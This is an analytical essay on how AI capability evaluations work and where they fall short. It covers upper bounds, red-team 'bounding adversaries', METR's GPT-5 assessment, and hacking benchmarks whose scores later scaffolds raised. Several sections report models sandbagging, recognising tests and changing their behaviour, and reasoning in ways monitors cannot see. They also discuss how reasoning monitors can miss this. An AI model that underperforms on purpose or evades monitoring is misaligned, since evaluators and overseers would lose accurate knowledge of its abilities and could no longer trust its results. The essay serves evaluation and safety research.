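*Misalignment Bounty* (2025) describes a prize contest that collected situations in which an AI agent misbehaved. The organisers ran each submission with an agent based on OpenAI's o3, used another model to pick out likely cases and then reviewed all the examples themselves. Contributors could keep refining a submission until it met the criteria, so the results can't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. But this kind of persistence is useful for finding out what a model can do.

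Biology testing is harder to open to the public. A contest with real capability questions could spread dangerous knowledge, and a developer would take a serious risk by giving strangers a helpful-only model. Experts would also have to grade the answers, which would cost far more than checking for hidden text. A few vetted teams, each with full access and free to choose its own methods, would probably be more practical. Their combined hours might be well below 5,000, but the teams would be less likely to share the same blind spot.

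## The case that no amount of effort shows a capability is absent

Better scaffolds, more attempts and more skilled testers raise the chance of finding a capability that a model has, but they can't prove that a capability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that more thorough testing can't remove this limit. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

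Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing gives a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. If a model completes a task in a test, it can do at least that much, however the testers got it to. If it fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers didn't bring it out. To tell which, testers would have to know that they had got the model's best possible performance, and Barnett and Thiergart say that no principled method exists for checking this. Even if the last ten changes to a scaffold made no difference, the eleventh might. Further training, a new tool or a new way of interacting with the model could therefore succeed later where the test failed.

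Testing the parts of a dangerous capability separately doesn't show that the capability is absent. A model might narrowly fail at each of five skills that an attack requires, but models can learn from material in the prompt, so a user who supplies a good protocol and a few worked examples might enable it to succeed at all five. Testers also look only for capabilities they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained partly on genomic data might spot biological threats that humans miss, and nobody would have written a test for that ability.

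OpenAI accepts part of this argument when it calls GPT-5's capability results a lower bound. Yet the same system card concludes that the GPT-5 models don't reach OpenAI's threshold for high cyber risk, which is effectively an upper bound. A developer can hardly release a model without making some judgement of this kind. OpenAI was more cautious about biology. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe harm, but it thought the model was on the cusp of being able to, so it applied the safeguards for High capability anyway. It therefore didn't have to show that GPT-5 was below High, but it still had to judge that the model was below Critical.

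Barnett and Thiergart say only that a failure on its own isn't strong evidence that a capability is absent. Testers can strengthen that evidence by looking into why the model failed. When METR tested GPT-5 on software tasks, it classified the failures by cause. For at least seven tasks at which GPT-5 never succeeded, METR was confident that the cause was a real limit on the model's ability and not a fault in the test. A new method could still prove METR wrong, but METR's finding is better evidence than an unexplained score of zero.

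Barnett and Thiergart also concede that, to assess misuse, testers need to consider only what people can get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. In principle, testers who are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities could show that the attackers won't find any. But they think it extremely likely that current tests fall short of this standard.

### Standing in for the attacker

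*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this idea into a procedure for estimating an upper limit on the harm a particular model could do in a particular setting. The developer first chooses a measure of harm, such as how many backdoors the model inserts into a company's code each month. It then builds a test task that resembles the real one, gets the model to perform as well as it can, and uses the result to estimate the limit in actual use.

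To make that estimate an upper bound, the developer uses a "bounding adversary", a red team at least as dangerous as the people it is worried about. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who would try to use the model, and each is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get the model to help with an attack, the terrorists probably can't either.

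Whether this works depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill, so hours and headcount are relevant. At 40 hours a week, 100 contractors would pass the 5,000 hours spent red-teaming GPT-5 early in their second week. If they fail against the model with its safeguards on, the bound lasts only until someone finds a jailbreak, whereas a bound from testing a helpful-only version doesn't depend on the safeguards.

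The bound has to be temporary because scaffolds and training methods keep improving. Redwood doubts that any developer could assemble a team to substitute for the whole machine learning research community, so it proposes that developers assess a model under fixed conditions and repeat the test as methods advance. Because the red team and the terrorists can read the same published research, the red team only has to be better at using it and doesn't need to invent better methods than everyone else.

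This leaves a gap between the discovery of a method and the next test. A lone terrorist is unlikely to exploit that gap with an unpublished technique, but a state with its own AI researchers might.

Re-testing is also much less useful once the developer loses control of the model. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can respond to a bad result by tightening safeguards or withdrawing the model. If anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the developer can't recall the copies when a later test reveals a danger. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers often have an advantage because they can use helpful-only versions and fine-tuning, and that a thief with the weights could use fine-tuning too. They cite experts who believe that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models.

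### METR's margin for GPT-5

Testers can also leave a margin for abilities they may have missed. They then claim only that the model is far enough below a dangerous level of capability that a plausible amount of undiscovered ability wouldn't bring it to that level. METR added such a margin to its three-week assessment of GPT-5.

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also thought GPT-5 was unlikely to be capable of sabotaging AI development, strategically misleading researchers about its abilities, or copying itself and continuing to run outside human control. It expected these conclusions to hold for further development that improved the model by no more than the jump from o3 to GPT-5.

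METR's main measure gives a rough idea of how large that is. It estimates how long humans take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, so another 50% increase would bring it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 already ran from 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR's conclusions therefore depend on its judgement that the dangerous capabilities correspond to task lengths well above this whole range.

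In a November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR described how it predicts what future models will be able to do. It checks whether the new model fits the historical trend, extends that trend, and compares the predicted abilities with those that each kind of catastrophe would require. This works as long as progress stays near the trend. Barnett and Thiergart warn that progress may depart from it, since even a modest advance in elicitation could bring several capabilities within reach at once.

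METR's confidence in its GPT-5 results came more from information OpenAI provided than from the three weeks of testing. The scores would have meant little if GPT-5 had been underperforming on purpose (sandbagging), so METR looked for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI let it see for some of the tests. An automated monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. When METR's staff read some of the reasoning, they found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test and changed its approach accordingly. In one run it named the exact METR task, while in others it guessed the wrong evaluator.

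METR also asked OpenAI to answer what it calls an assurance checklist. Besides the assurance about elicitation techniques, OpenAI's answers included these:

- It had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities that METR measured were in line with the increase in training compute.
- It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.

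METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than it had in its earlier pre-release evaluations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits both the checklist and the review of GPT-5's reasoning. More testing time couldn't have replaced OpenAI's answers, because a tester could spend 5,000 hours in a chat window without learning whether the developer had trained the model to conceal its reasoning.

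A developer's assurances depend on its honesty and cover only what its staff know, so they can't rule out a technique that nobody has discovered. Outside readers can't check the exact wording of OpenAI's answers because METR redacted it, although Lucas Sato of METR says that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. The wording can matter. For GPT-5, OpenAI said it knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR records OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any such technique, which is more useful because METR can then try the technique itself.

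In a June 2026 report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that developers need to make sure their models aren't just getting better at evading monitoring. METR believed traditional pre-release testing couldn't confirm this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### When a model recognises the test

An upper bound on a model's capabilities is hardest to establish when the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on tests. Ordinary errors vary from one run to the next, so a different prompt or another 50 attempts may get past them. But a model that sandbags whenever it recognises a test may fail all 50, and its wrong answers will look like ignorance. Adding a margin to the measured result may not help either, since nobody knows how much ability the model is hiding. METR acknowledged that it had used no rigorous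 countermeasures with GPT-5 and that a sufficiently capable model could undermine its tests, though it thought GPT-5 was very unlikely to do so undetected.

Fine-tuning is more promising than extra prompting. According to Redwood Research, training a helpful-only model should remove any reluctance that shows up across many tasks, such as an aversion to causing harm. This training may miss a model that underperforms only on the few tasks that matter most. The developer can then train the model on dangerous tasks directly, but this works only if the model also underperforms during the training. If the developer trains on five of ten such tasks and tests on the other five, a model that sandbags on just one of the test tasks may still do so after training.

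Drawing out a capability also requires someone who knows what a good answer looks like. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might reveal a hidden ability to exploit known software vulnerabilities, because people can supply examples, but it can't do this for kinds of vulnerability that nobody has found. OpenAI's biology thresholds differ in a similar way. The High threshold concerns help with known threats, for which experts could write training examples, whereas Critical includes new threats, for which there may be no examples.

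Redwood also lists signs that a model might be sandbagging, such as doing oddly badly on a few tasks that should be easy for it or falling below the trend set by earlier models. When Redwood wrote this, it thought models were barely capable of the deceptive reasoning involved. That is no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI found examples of sandbagging when it tested GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, although OpenAI said this did not mean that Astra routinely deceives users.

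Small deviations from a trend are hard to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that results on OpenAI's High-level biology tests were slightly lower for GPT-6.2 Astra than before, and worried that the model might be sandbagging. A drop that small could just as easily come from chance or a change in training.

Models now often notice when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported this result, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). But alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, not how much it can do. A model can also consider that it may be in a test without underperforming, and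 people who know they are sitting an exam usually try harder.

The evidence about how this awareness affects behaviour is mixed. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one evaluation and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions. So the models could partly tell tests from real work, but they also suspected tests that weren't happening. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reasoned a great deal about tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. If they had been behaving well only for the evaluators, they should have respected warnings more often in the tests.

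In its own audit, Anthropic scored 43% of transcripts as showing that Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested and that this awareness affected a choice it made. But cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company barely estimated the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. For biology, the most useful figure would be how much a model's scores change when it believes the questions come from a real user.

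Written reasoning has also become a less reliable guide to whether a model is sandbagging. Anthropic's interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, indicated that the earlier Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. AISI also tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports, while the limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning found no clear evidence of sandbagging, but the same result for Astra would be weaker evidence that it wasn't sandbagging.

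Making tests more realistic probably helps more than making them longer. AISI built a scaffold that imitates a coding agent's working environment inside an AI company, and models in it considered the possibility of a test substantially less often than with an existing tool. A biology test might similarly need to look like an ordinary researcher's project, with the dangerous question placed among weeks of routine work.

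### Any future method or a named attacker

Barnett and Thiergart are right that testing can't show that no future method will draw a capability out of a model. But developers rarely need to show this. Before a release, they need to know whether particular people could misuse the model over a particular period, and testing can support some claims about that.

| Claim | Can testing support it? | What could make it false |
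|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ever get this capability from the model | No | Any better method |
| Lone attackers using the developer's service can't get it before the next test | Yes, if a stronger red team has tried and failed | A new method, stolen weights, or a model that does worse in tests than in real use |
| A hostile state can't get it this year | Only weakly | Secret data and methods that the testers lack |
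| Nobody who downloads the weights will get it | Only as a forecast | Later fine-tuning that the developer can't prevent |
| The model won't use it when acting on its own | Only with good evidence against sandbagging | Abilities that the testers never elicited |

Sandbagging threatens these claims to different degrees. If a model underperforms for everyone, a test that misses its hidden ability may still correctly predict what a terrorist could do with it. The test underestimates the risk if the model performs worse for testers than for attackers, so it matters whether models can tell the two apart. When the concern is a model acting on its own, even an ability it hides from everyone is dangerous, and a red team more skilled than any human attacker provides little reassurance.

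Anthropic's biology testing of Mythos 5.2 shows how much a result of this kind can establish. In one exercise, 16 people worked with the model on a project involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Still, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly judged poorly, for example by overrating the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second biology threshold.

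Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but expected someone to eventually find a way around these failures, and wasn't convinced that Anthropic's method would give advance warning. The low feasibility scores are good evidence about what similar teams could do in a similar time with the tools of late 2026. A better scaffold, perhaps one that checks the model's ideas against the literature before anyone acts on them, would be a reason to run the exercise again.

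## Capabilities that testing missed and later work found

There are some clear cases of later work finding capabilities that earlier tests missed, nearly all in hacking. In several famous cases, the gap is smaller when the original papers are compared, and no public case in biology holds up. No test proves a capability absent, but how reasonably a developer can hope that its own tests miss very little depends partly on how often such misses have occurred.

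### What counts as a miss

Showing that testing missed a capability requires a documented test in which a model failed or scored poorly, and a later success by the same model at the same task. That success must come from better testing, so it doesn't count if the developer retrained the model in between, the model could have memorised the answers or looked them up, or the testers made the scoring more lenient.

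Each of these conditions guards against an easy mistake. Developers often update a model after release and keep its name. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compares GPT-5 with the latest versions of its older models and warns that the older models' scores may differ slightly from those it published at launch.

Leaked answers and changed tests cause similar confusion. OpenAI's system card for an earlier product, *ChatGPT agent*, focused on hacking runs without web browsing, so that the agent couldn't look up published solutions. OpenAI had also switched to a harder set of challenges, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. Comparing the old and new scores directly would have made its models seem to have got worse at hacking. Switching to an easier set could likewise look like the discovery of a new skill.

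A capability counts as missed here only if someone tested for it and didn't find it. If nobody tested for it, the gap is in the choice of what to test, which a wider range of testers might fill.

### Better scaffolds

The best-documented misses date from 2024 and involve models now long out of date. For Meta's suite of security tests, *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) asked models to exploit small programs containing a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. A model earned one point for putting the required value into memory and half a point for overwriting the memory with something else. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

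The set-up gave the models little chance because they received the program's source code and had to reply with only the input, without writing out any reasoning or running the program. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, repeated the test with a scaffold called Naptime, which let a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and inspect the program in a debugger, with up to 16 steps per attempt. Software checked each solution.

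They also reran the original prompt, so their figures for GPT-4 Turbo separate the effect of the scaffold from that of extra attempts. The table includes a second group of tests, on more advanced memory flaws, in which the model had to make a program crash.

| Tests | Method | Score, 1 attempt | Best score, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
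| Advanced memory flaws | Original prompt, better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Advanced memory flaws | Naptime | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory flaws, shortcut removed | Original prompt, better crash detection | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Advanced memory flaws, shortcut removed | Naptime | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The original buffer overflow test clearly missed a capability. The scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.71. An update to the model can't explain the difference, because the model still did badly with the original prompt. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because Bhatt and colleagues generated their test programs at random to prevent it.

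Running the original test more often wouldn't have found this ability. Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised the score to 0.20, but every success was worth only half a point, so GPT-4 Turbo must have earned partial credit on about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none. Glazunov and Brand expected the score from that approach to level off at around 0.5 no matter how many attempts they allowed.

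Naptime's gain on advanced memory flaws is smaller than the rise from 24% to 76% that is usually reported. GPT-4 Turbo's published score was 16%, so the 24% must belong to another model. Glazunov and Brand had also added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, which by itself doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 16% to 32%. They then noticed that some programs had an easy, unintended solution. With that solution removed, Naptime raised the 20-attempt score from 32% to 55%, a gain of 23 percentage points instead of 52. It raised the single-attempt score by only six points.

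Better scaffolding didn't help every model. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tests, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with the original prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand thought a model needed a certain level of ability to manage so many tools at once.

The researchers also found that their own test had underestimated Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their prompt, like the original, did not mention that the program contained a vulnerability. When they added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, its score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

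More computing also raised scores, and the gain depended on how it was used. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 on the advanced tests with 20 attempts of 16 steps each, before the shortcut was removed. Doubling the number of attempts raised this to 0.68, while doubling the number of steps raised it to 0.76. At least for this model, a tester with a fixed computing budget would have done better with longer runs than with more attempts.

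Bhatt and colleagues' original test badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo's ability, but they may have been right in 2024 that models weren't about to disrupt cybersecurity. Glazunov and Brand still thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. The model didn't have to work out where to look in each test program, whereas much of real security research consists of finding the right place in a large system. Models have since overcome much of that difficulty, as GPT-6 Astra's attack on a web browser shows.

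### Five weeks of work on InterCode-CTF

A second case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking challenges from a practice site for high-school students. In 2023 its creators reported that GPT-4 had solved 40 of them. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, solved 81 of 85 with an agent that used GPT-4o for most of the work and o1-preview for planning. When GPT-4o also did the planning, the agent solved 79.

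Petrov and Volkov describe this as a rise from 40% to 92% with GPT-4o in five weeks, but the 40% was GPT-4's score on a larger set of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks, mostly because these relied on unavailable online resources. When they ran GPT-4 with the basic agent on the other 85, it solved 40, or 47%.

The proper baseline is GPT-4o in the basic agent, where it solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt each and 43 with ten. The improved agent solved 79 with only five attempts per task, so repeated sampling can't explain the difference.

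Turtayev and colleagues showed how much the 2023 method would have missed if someone had relied on it to judge GPT-4o. This case is still not quite a standard miss, because they measured the model's low starting score themselves in the same project, and nobody had published it as an assessment of the model.

Some of the causes were mundane. The basic agent could remember only its last five steps and saw only 500 characters of each result. It was also limited to ten turns. It often found the hidden text, which was the hard part, but ran out of turns before it could submit it, and the test recorded a failure.

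The largest improvement came from having the model write down a thought before each action, a method called ReAct. Turtayev and colleagues had already given the agent extra software, and they later added a planning step and more turns. They then tested the finished agent with one component changed at a time. It solved three fewer tasks without the planning step, four fewer with a limit of ten turns instead of 30, and eight fewer with the original way of reading the model's commands. A team that overlooked any one of these improvements could still have got most of the result.

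Elaborate engineering mattered less than earlier work had suggested. Another team had reached 72% with special interactive tools and attributed its success largely to them, but Turtayev and colleagues did better without such tools. They also tried Tree of Thoughts, which explores several possible actions at each step and keeps the most promising, but it did no better than their simpler agent, which had failed on four tasks. Better elicitation can stop revealing new capabilities, at least on an easy test.

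Leaked answers may explain part of the rise. When one of the team's agents got stuck, it occasionally submitted the answer to a different challenge, which suggests it had seen some answers in training. The team then told an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven took only a turn or two, which might just mean those tasks were easy. Excluding all nine, GPT-4o still solved at least 70 of the other 76 tasks, but memorised answers could have helped with some of those too. Turtayev and colleagues believe most of the improvement is genuine but admit they couldn't settle the question.

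### When testers catch the problem themselves

METR nearly missed some of the capabilities of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini when it tested them between late August and early September 2024. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that in basic scaffolds, the models wrote good plans and gave useful suggestions but used tools poorly and responded badly to feedback. METR then tried scaffolds in which the models advised other agents, and performance rose to about the level of the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

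METR reported both results, so this isn't a miss. But if it had stopped after the basic scaffolds, it would have ranked the new models below a public one that they could match. Even after more work on the scaffold, METR expected its o1 results to be underestimates, according to *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), because its agents had limited computing time and its staff had limited time to improve the scaffolds. METR declined to set a confident upper bound because a small amount of scaffold work had already raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

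These cases suggest that hours do matter. Turtayev and colleagues' agent improved steadily over weeks of work, and METR could have benefited from more time. The gains came from time spent changing the method. Rerunning GPT-4 Turbo with the original CyberSecEval prompt for another month would have used many machine-hours and found almost nothing.

### More attempts and longer runs

ChatGPT agent failed 16 attempts at a simulated network, then succeeded once in 30 attempts when OpenAI retested it. The success needed no new method. OpenAI attributes it to the larger number of attempts, and chance could easily produce such a difference. The earlier tests therefore probably missed this capability, although OpenAI retested the latest version of the agent, which may have changed slightly since its release.

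The missed capability was also minor. The agent had to find weak login details, move between two machines and exploit a planted flaw to gain higher privileges. OpenAI regards this as a light test, and a model that passes it is still some way from posing a significant cyber risk. The agent failed all 30 attempts at each of the other four scenarios.

Partial progress in the original tests would have been a poor predictor of this success. OpenAI had recorded which intermediate steps each model completed. Without hints, ChatGPT agent did marginally better than o3 and worse than o4-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI judged it still far from the goal, which it reached a few weeks later.

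The GPT-5 tests may also have missed a capability, though nobody has confirmed this. The smaller version of GPT-5's reasoning model solved the same scenario twice in 30 attempts, while the full version never did. With hints, the smaller version was also the first model to solve a harder scenario, which imitates an online retailer's network. OpenAI thinks the smaller version probably did better because the full version typically stopped sooner. If so, the full version might succeed when testers get it to keep working.

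### Wrong answer keys

Testers can also mark a model's correct answer wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The graders had first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model found.

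An automated check after the final runs also found two questions that left some conventions unspecified, so more than one answer could be correct. Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to accept the conventions they had seen used. With 50 questions, each disputed answer changes a score by two percentage points.

Correcting a wrong answer key credits the model for a problem it had already solved, without making the scoring more lenient. These false failures don't count as misses in the published record because the researchers caught them and reported corrected scores. But they show that a wrong key can make a test underestimate a model, and no scaffold can fix that.

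Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose five answers in a 100-question key are wrong. A weak model that solves 30 of the problems loses one or two points, while a model that solves all 100 loses five, and those five look like the only questions it can't solve. If a developer sets its danger threshold near the top of the scale, these errors could keep a model's score below it.

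Testers who spent more hours using the same answer key would keep marking the same correct answers wrong. Someone has to recheck the questions on which the model and the experts disagree. They can settle a physics question by redoing the calculation, but a question about troubleshooting a laboratory procedure may require an experiment, which few testers have time to run before a release.

### Discoveries by users

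Many more people use a model after its release than test it beforehand, and some of them get remarkable results. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. Some of the people prompting the agents had no formal mathematical expertise. So a tester doesn't always need to be an expert to find an advanced ability, especially when someone else can check the answer.

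A capability discovered later counts as a miss only if testers had already tried the same model on comparable problems and recorded a failure. Otherwise, testers may just not have looked for it. Developers can't test everything. If a developer concentrates on weapons and hacking before a release, it hasn't failed at elicitation just because a user later proves a theorem with the model.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmark scores reflect peculiarities of the test environment as well as the ability being measured. It recommends open-world evaluations, which can give earlier warning of abilities that standard benchmarks miss. It also points out that benchmarks can overestimate progress. A list of only missed capabilities leaves out models that did well on a test and then disappointed in practice, so it can't show which error is more common.

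### Why biology has no confirmed case

No public biology case meets the definition of a miss. The candidates fail for different reasons.

One case concerns o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* argues that OpenAI never ruled out dangerous biology capabilities in this model. According to the post, o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI never explained why it thought the model wouldn't give meaningful help to someone trying to cause harm.

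OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology, yet SecureBio's manual red-teaming later found the helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and o3 broadly similar in capability. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the ordinary versions scored 41.4% and 42.0%, compared with 22.6% for human experts. Testers had found the ability, as these high scores show, but OpenAI may have misjudged what the scores meant. Longer testing wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

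One biology test of ChatGPT agent may have missed a capability. The agent couldn't install or run a piece of design software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as if it came from the real tool. With a working copy, the agent might have done much better, or it might have been unable to use the software anyway.

OpenAI also had seven outside experts spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. The agent answered questions at close to a specialist's level, but did worse on tasks that involved operating software and websites. OpenAI suggests that incomplete responses and technical glitches may have caused this. The experts spent at most 35 hours in total, which left little time to fix glitches and try again. No public retest has shown that the same agent succeeds once the faults are fixed, which would mean the original testing missed a biology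 capability.

A report that a user had obtained accurate, hazardous answers from ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 would be evidence of a failure in the safeguards rather than a capability that testing missed, because OpenAI had already treated both as High capability and designed their safeguards on that assumption. OpenAI had seen some such failures before it released the agent. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it either patched these or decided on review that the content was allowed.

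OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent gave novices no large benefit on quizzes about creating biological threats. People with scientific training outside biology took two quizzes, one with the agent and one without. Average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one subject, and 36.9% and 37.8% on the other. The participants used a near-final version of the product with its safeguards on, so a later study in which novices did much better with a helpful-only version wouldn't contradict this result.

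The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that biology tests seldom miss anything, because outsiders can rarely repeat them. Glazunov and Brand were able to take a published hacking test, pay for access to the same model and have a computer check the answers. Outsiders trying to repeat a biology test would usually lack the private questions, a helpful-only model and experts to grade the answers. A biology test could have the same fault as the original CyberSecEval test, which gave the model no room to reason and no tools, and nobody outside the developer and its contractors would be able to find out.

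## How large the elicitation gap has measured

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got from a model and what better elicitation gets from the same model. Several groups have measured it, and their results range from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points. The cases people remember, such as Naptime, are the ones where later work found a large gap, so they are a poor guide to its usual size.

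### Points, compute and task length

Most studies report the gap in percentage points. If a model solves 30% of the tasks in one set-up and 38% in another, the gap is 8 points. That number depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If every task is far too easy or far too hard for the model, even a much better set-up won't raise the score.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed training compute as a common unit for measuring gains from different techniques. Suppose a model trained with compute C and then given a new technique performs as well as a model trained with more compute, C′, but without the technique. The technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is then C′/C.

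The size of a gain in this unit also depends on the test. On one mathematics benchmark, 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain on that benchmark is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute. On a question-answering test where ten times the compute raised the score by 15 points, the same 8-point gain would be equivalent to using only 10^(8/15), or about 3.4, times the compute.

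The third unit in common use is the time horizon, which METR estimated for o3 and GPT-5. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes at a set success rate. METR uses 50%, while other groups use 80%. Converting a longer horizon into percentage points requires knowing how many tasks of each length a test contains. A model whose horizon rises from 2 hours to 14 would barely improve its score on a test made up of ten-minute tasks. So there is no general way to compare the size of an 8-point gap with that of an eightfold compute gain or a sevenfold longer horizon.

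### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR estimated how much a modest extra effort could improve GPT-4's performance. It put together 195 tasks in 12 families. The tasks included building or repairing a small web server, answering difficult science questions, and making rough numerical estimates. Question answering and reasoning accounted for more than half the total weight.

METR used four scaffolds of increasing complexity, which roughly followed its own progress over the previous year:

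- a basic one that let the model run commands and Python code
- a version that used OpenAI's own format for messages and tools
- a version with added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning
- the same tools plus a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, which chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step

Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens. METR meant this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed, and scores had levelled off by that point.

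With the basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4, trained only to predict text, solved 5% of the tasks, while the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. The difference came from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. It was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own improvements then raised GPT-4's score from 30% to 38%.

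That last gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of about 6 points either way, so if the two estimates were independent, the true gain could be anything from roughly zero to 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, others can't easily make it dramatically more capable, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. It also found that two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than its basic scaffold with the same model, so testers can accidentally lower a model's score through their choice of scaffold.

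METR had several reasons to think its estimates might be too high. It had picked tasks of middling difficulty for these agents, where differences between agents look largest, and had kept some task families only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed at a task in them. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% figure may understate what that version could do.

Other considerations suggested instead that the elicitation gap could be larger. The tasks weren't chosen for being dangerous, and dangerous tasks may be further from what OpenAI had optimised GPT-4 to do, which would leave more easy gains. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it hadn't tried some obvious techniques, such as training the model on demonstrations by people. It had also designed its scaffolds mainly around GPT-4. If GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than it could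 have as a result, the measured difference between the two models was too large, making the elicitation gap look too small by comparison.

### The "five to twenty times" figure

According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research indicates that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The range appears to come from Davidson and colleagues, but they gave both figures as minimums. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase.

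Davidson and colleagues searched papers that had introduced new techniques for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. They ran no experiments of their own. In one paper, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model picked the one most likely to be right. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The technique was therefore worth more than a 26-fold increase in training compute, but the comparison can't show how much more.

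The gains varied enormously from one test to another, even for a single technique.

| Technique | Largest gain in compute | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 times, on facts, arithmetic and dates | None, on translation |
| Putting solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 times, on a language-understanding test | About 2 times, on two other tests |
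| Letting a model look up stored text | 43 times, on one set of articles | Almost none, on two other sets |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | More than 67 times, on hard mathematics | About 5 times, on easier science and mathematics |
| Training a model to follow instructions | More than 3,900 times, on following instructions | None, on many language tests |

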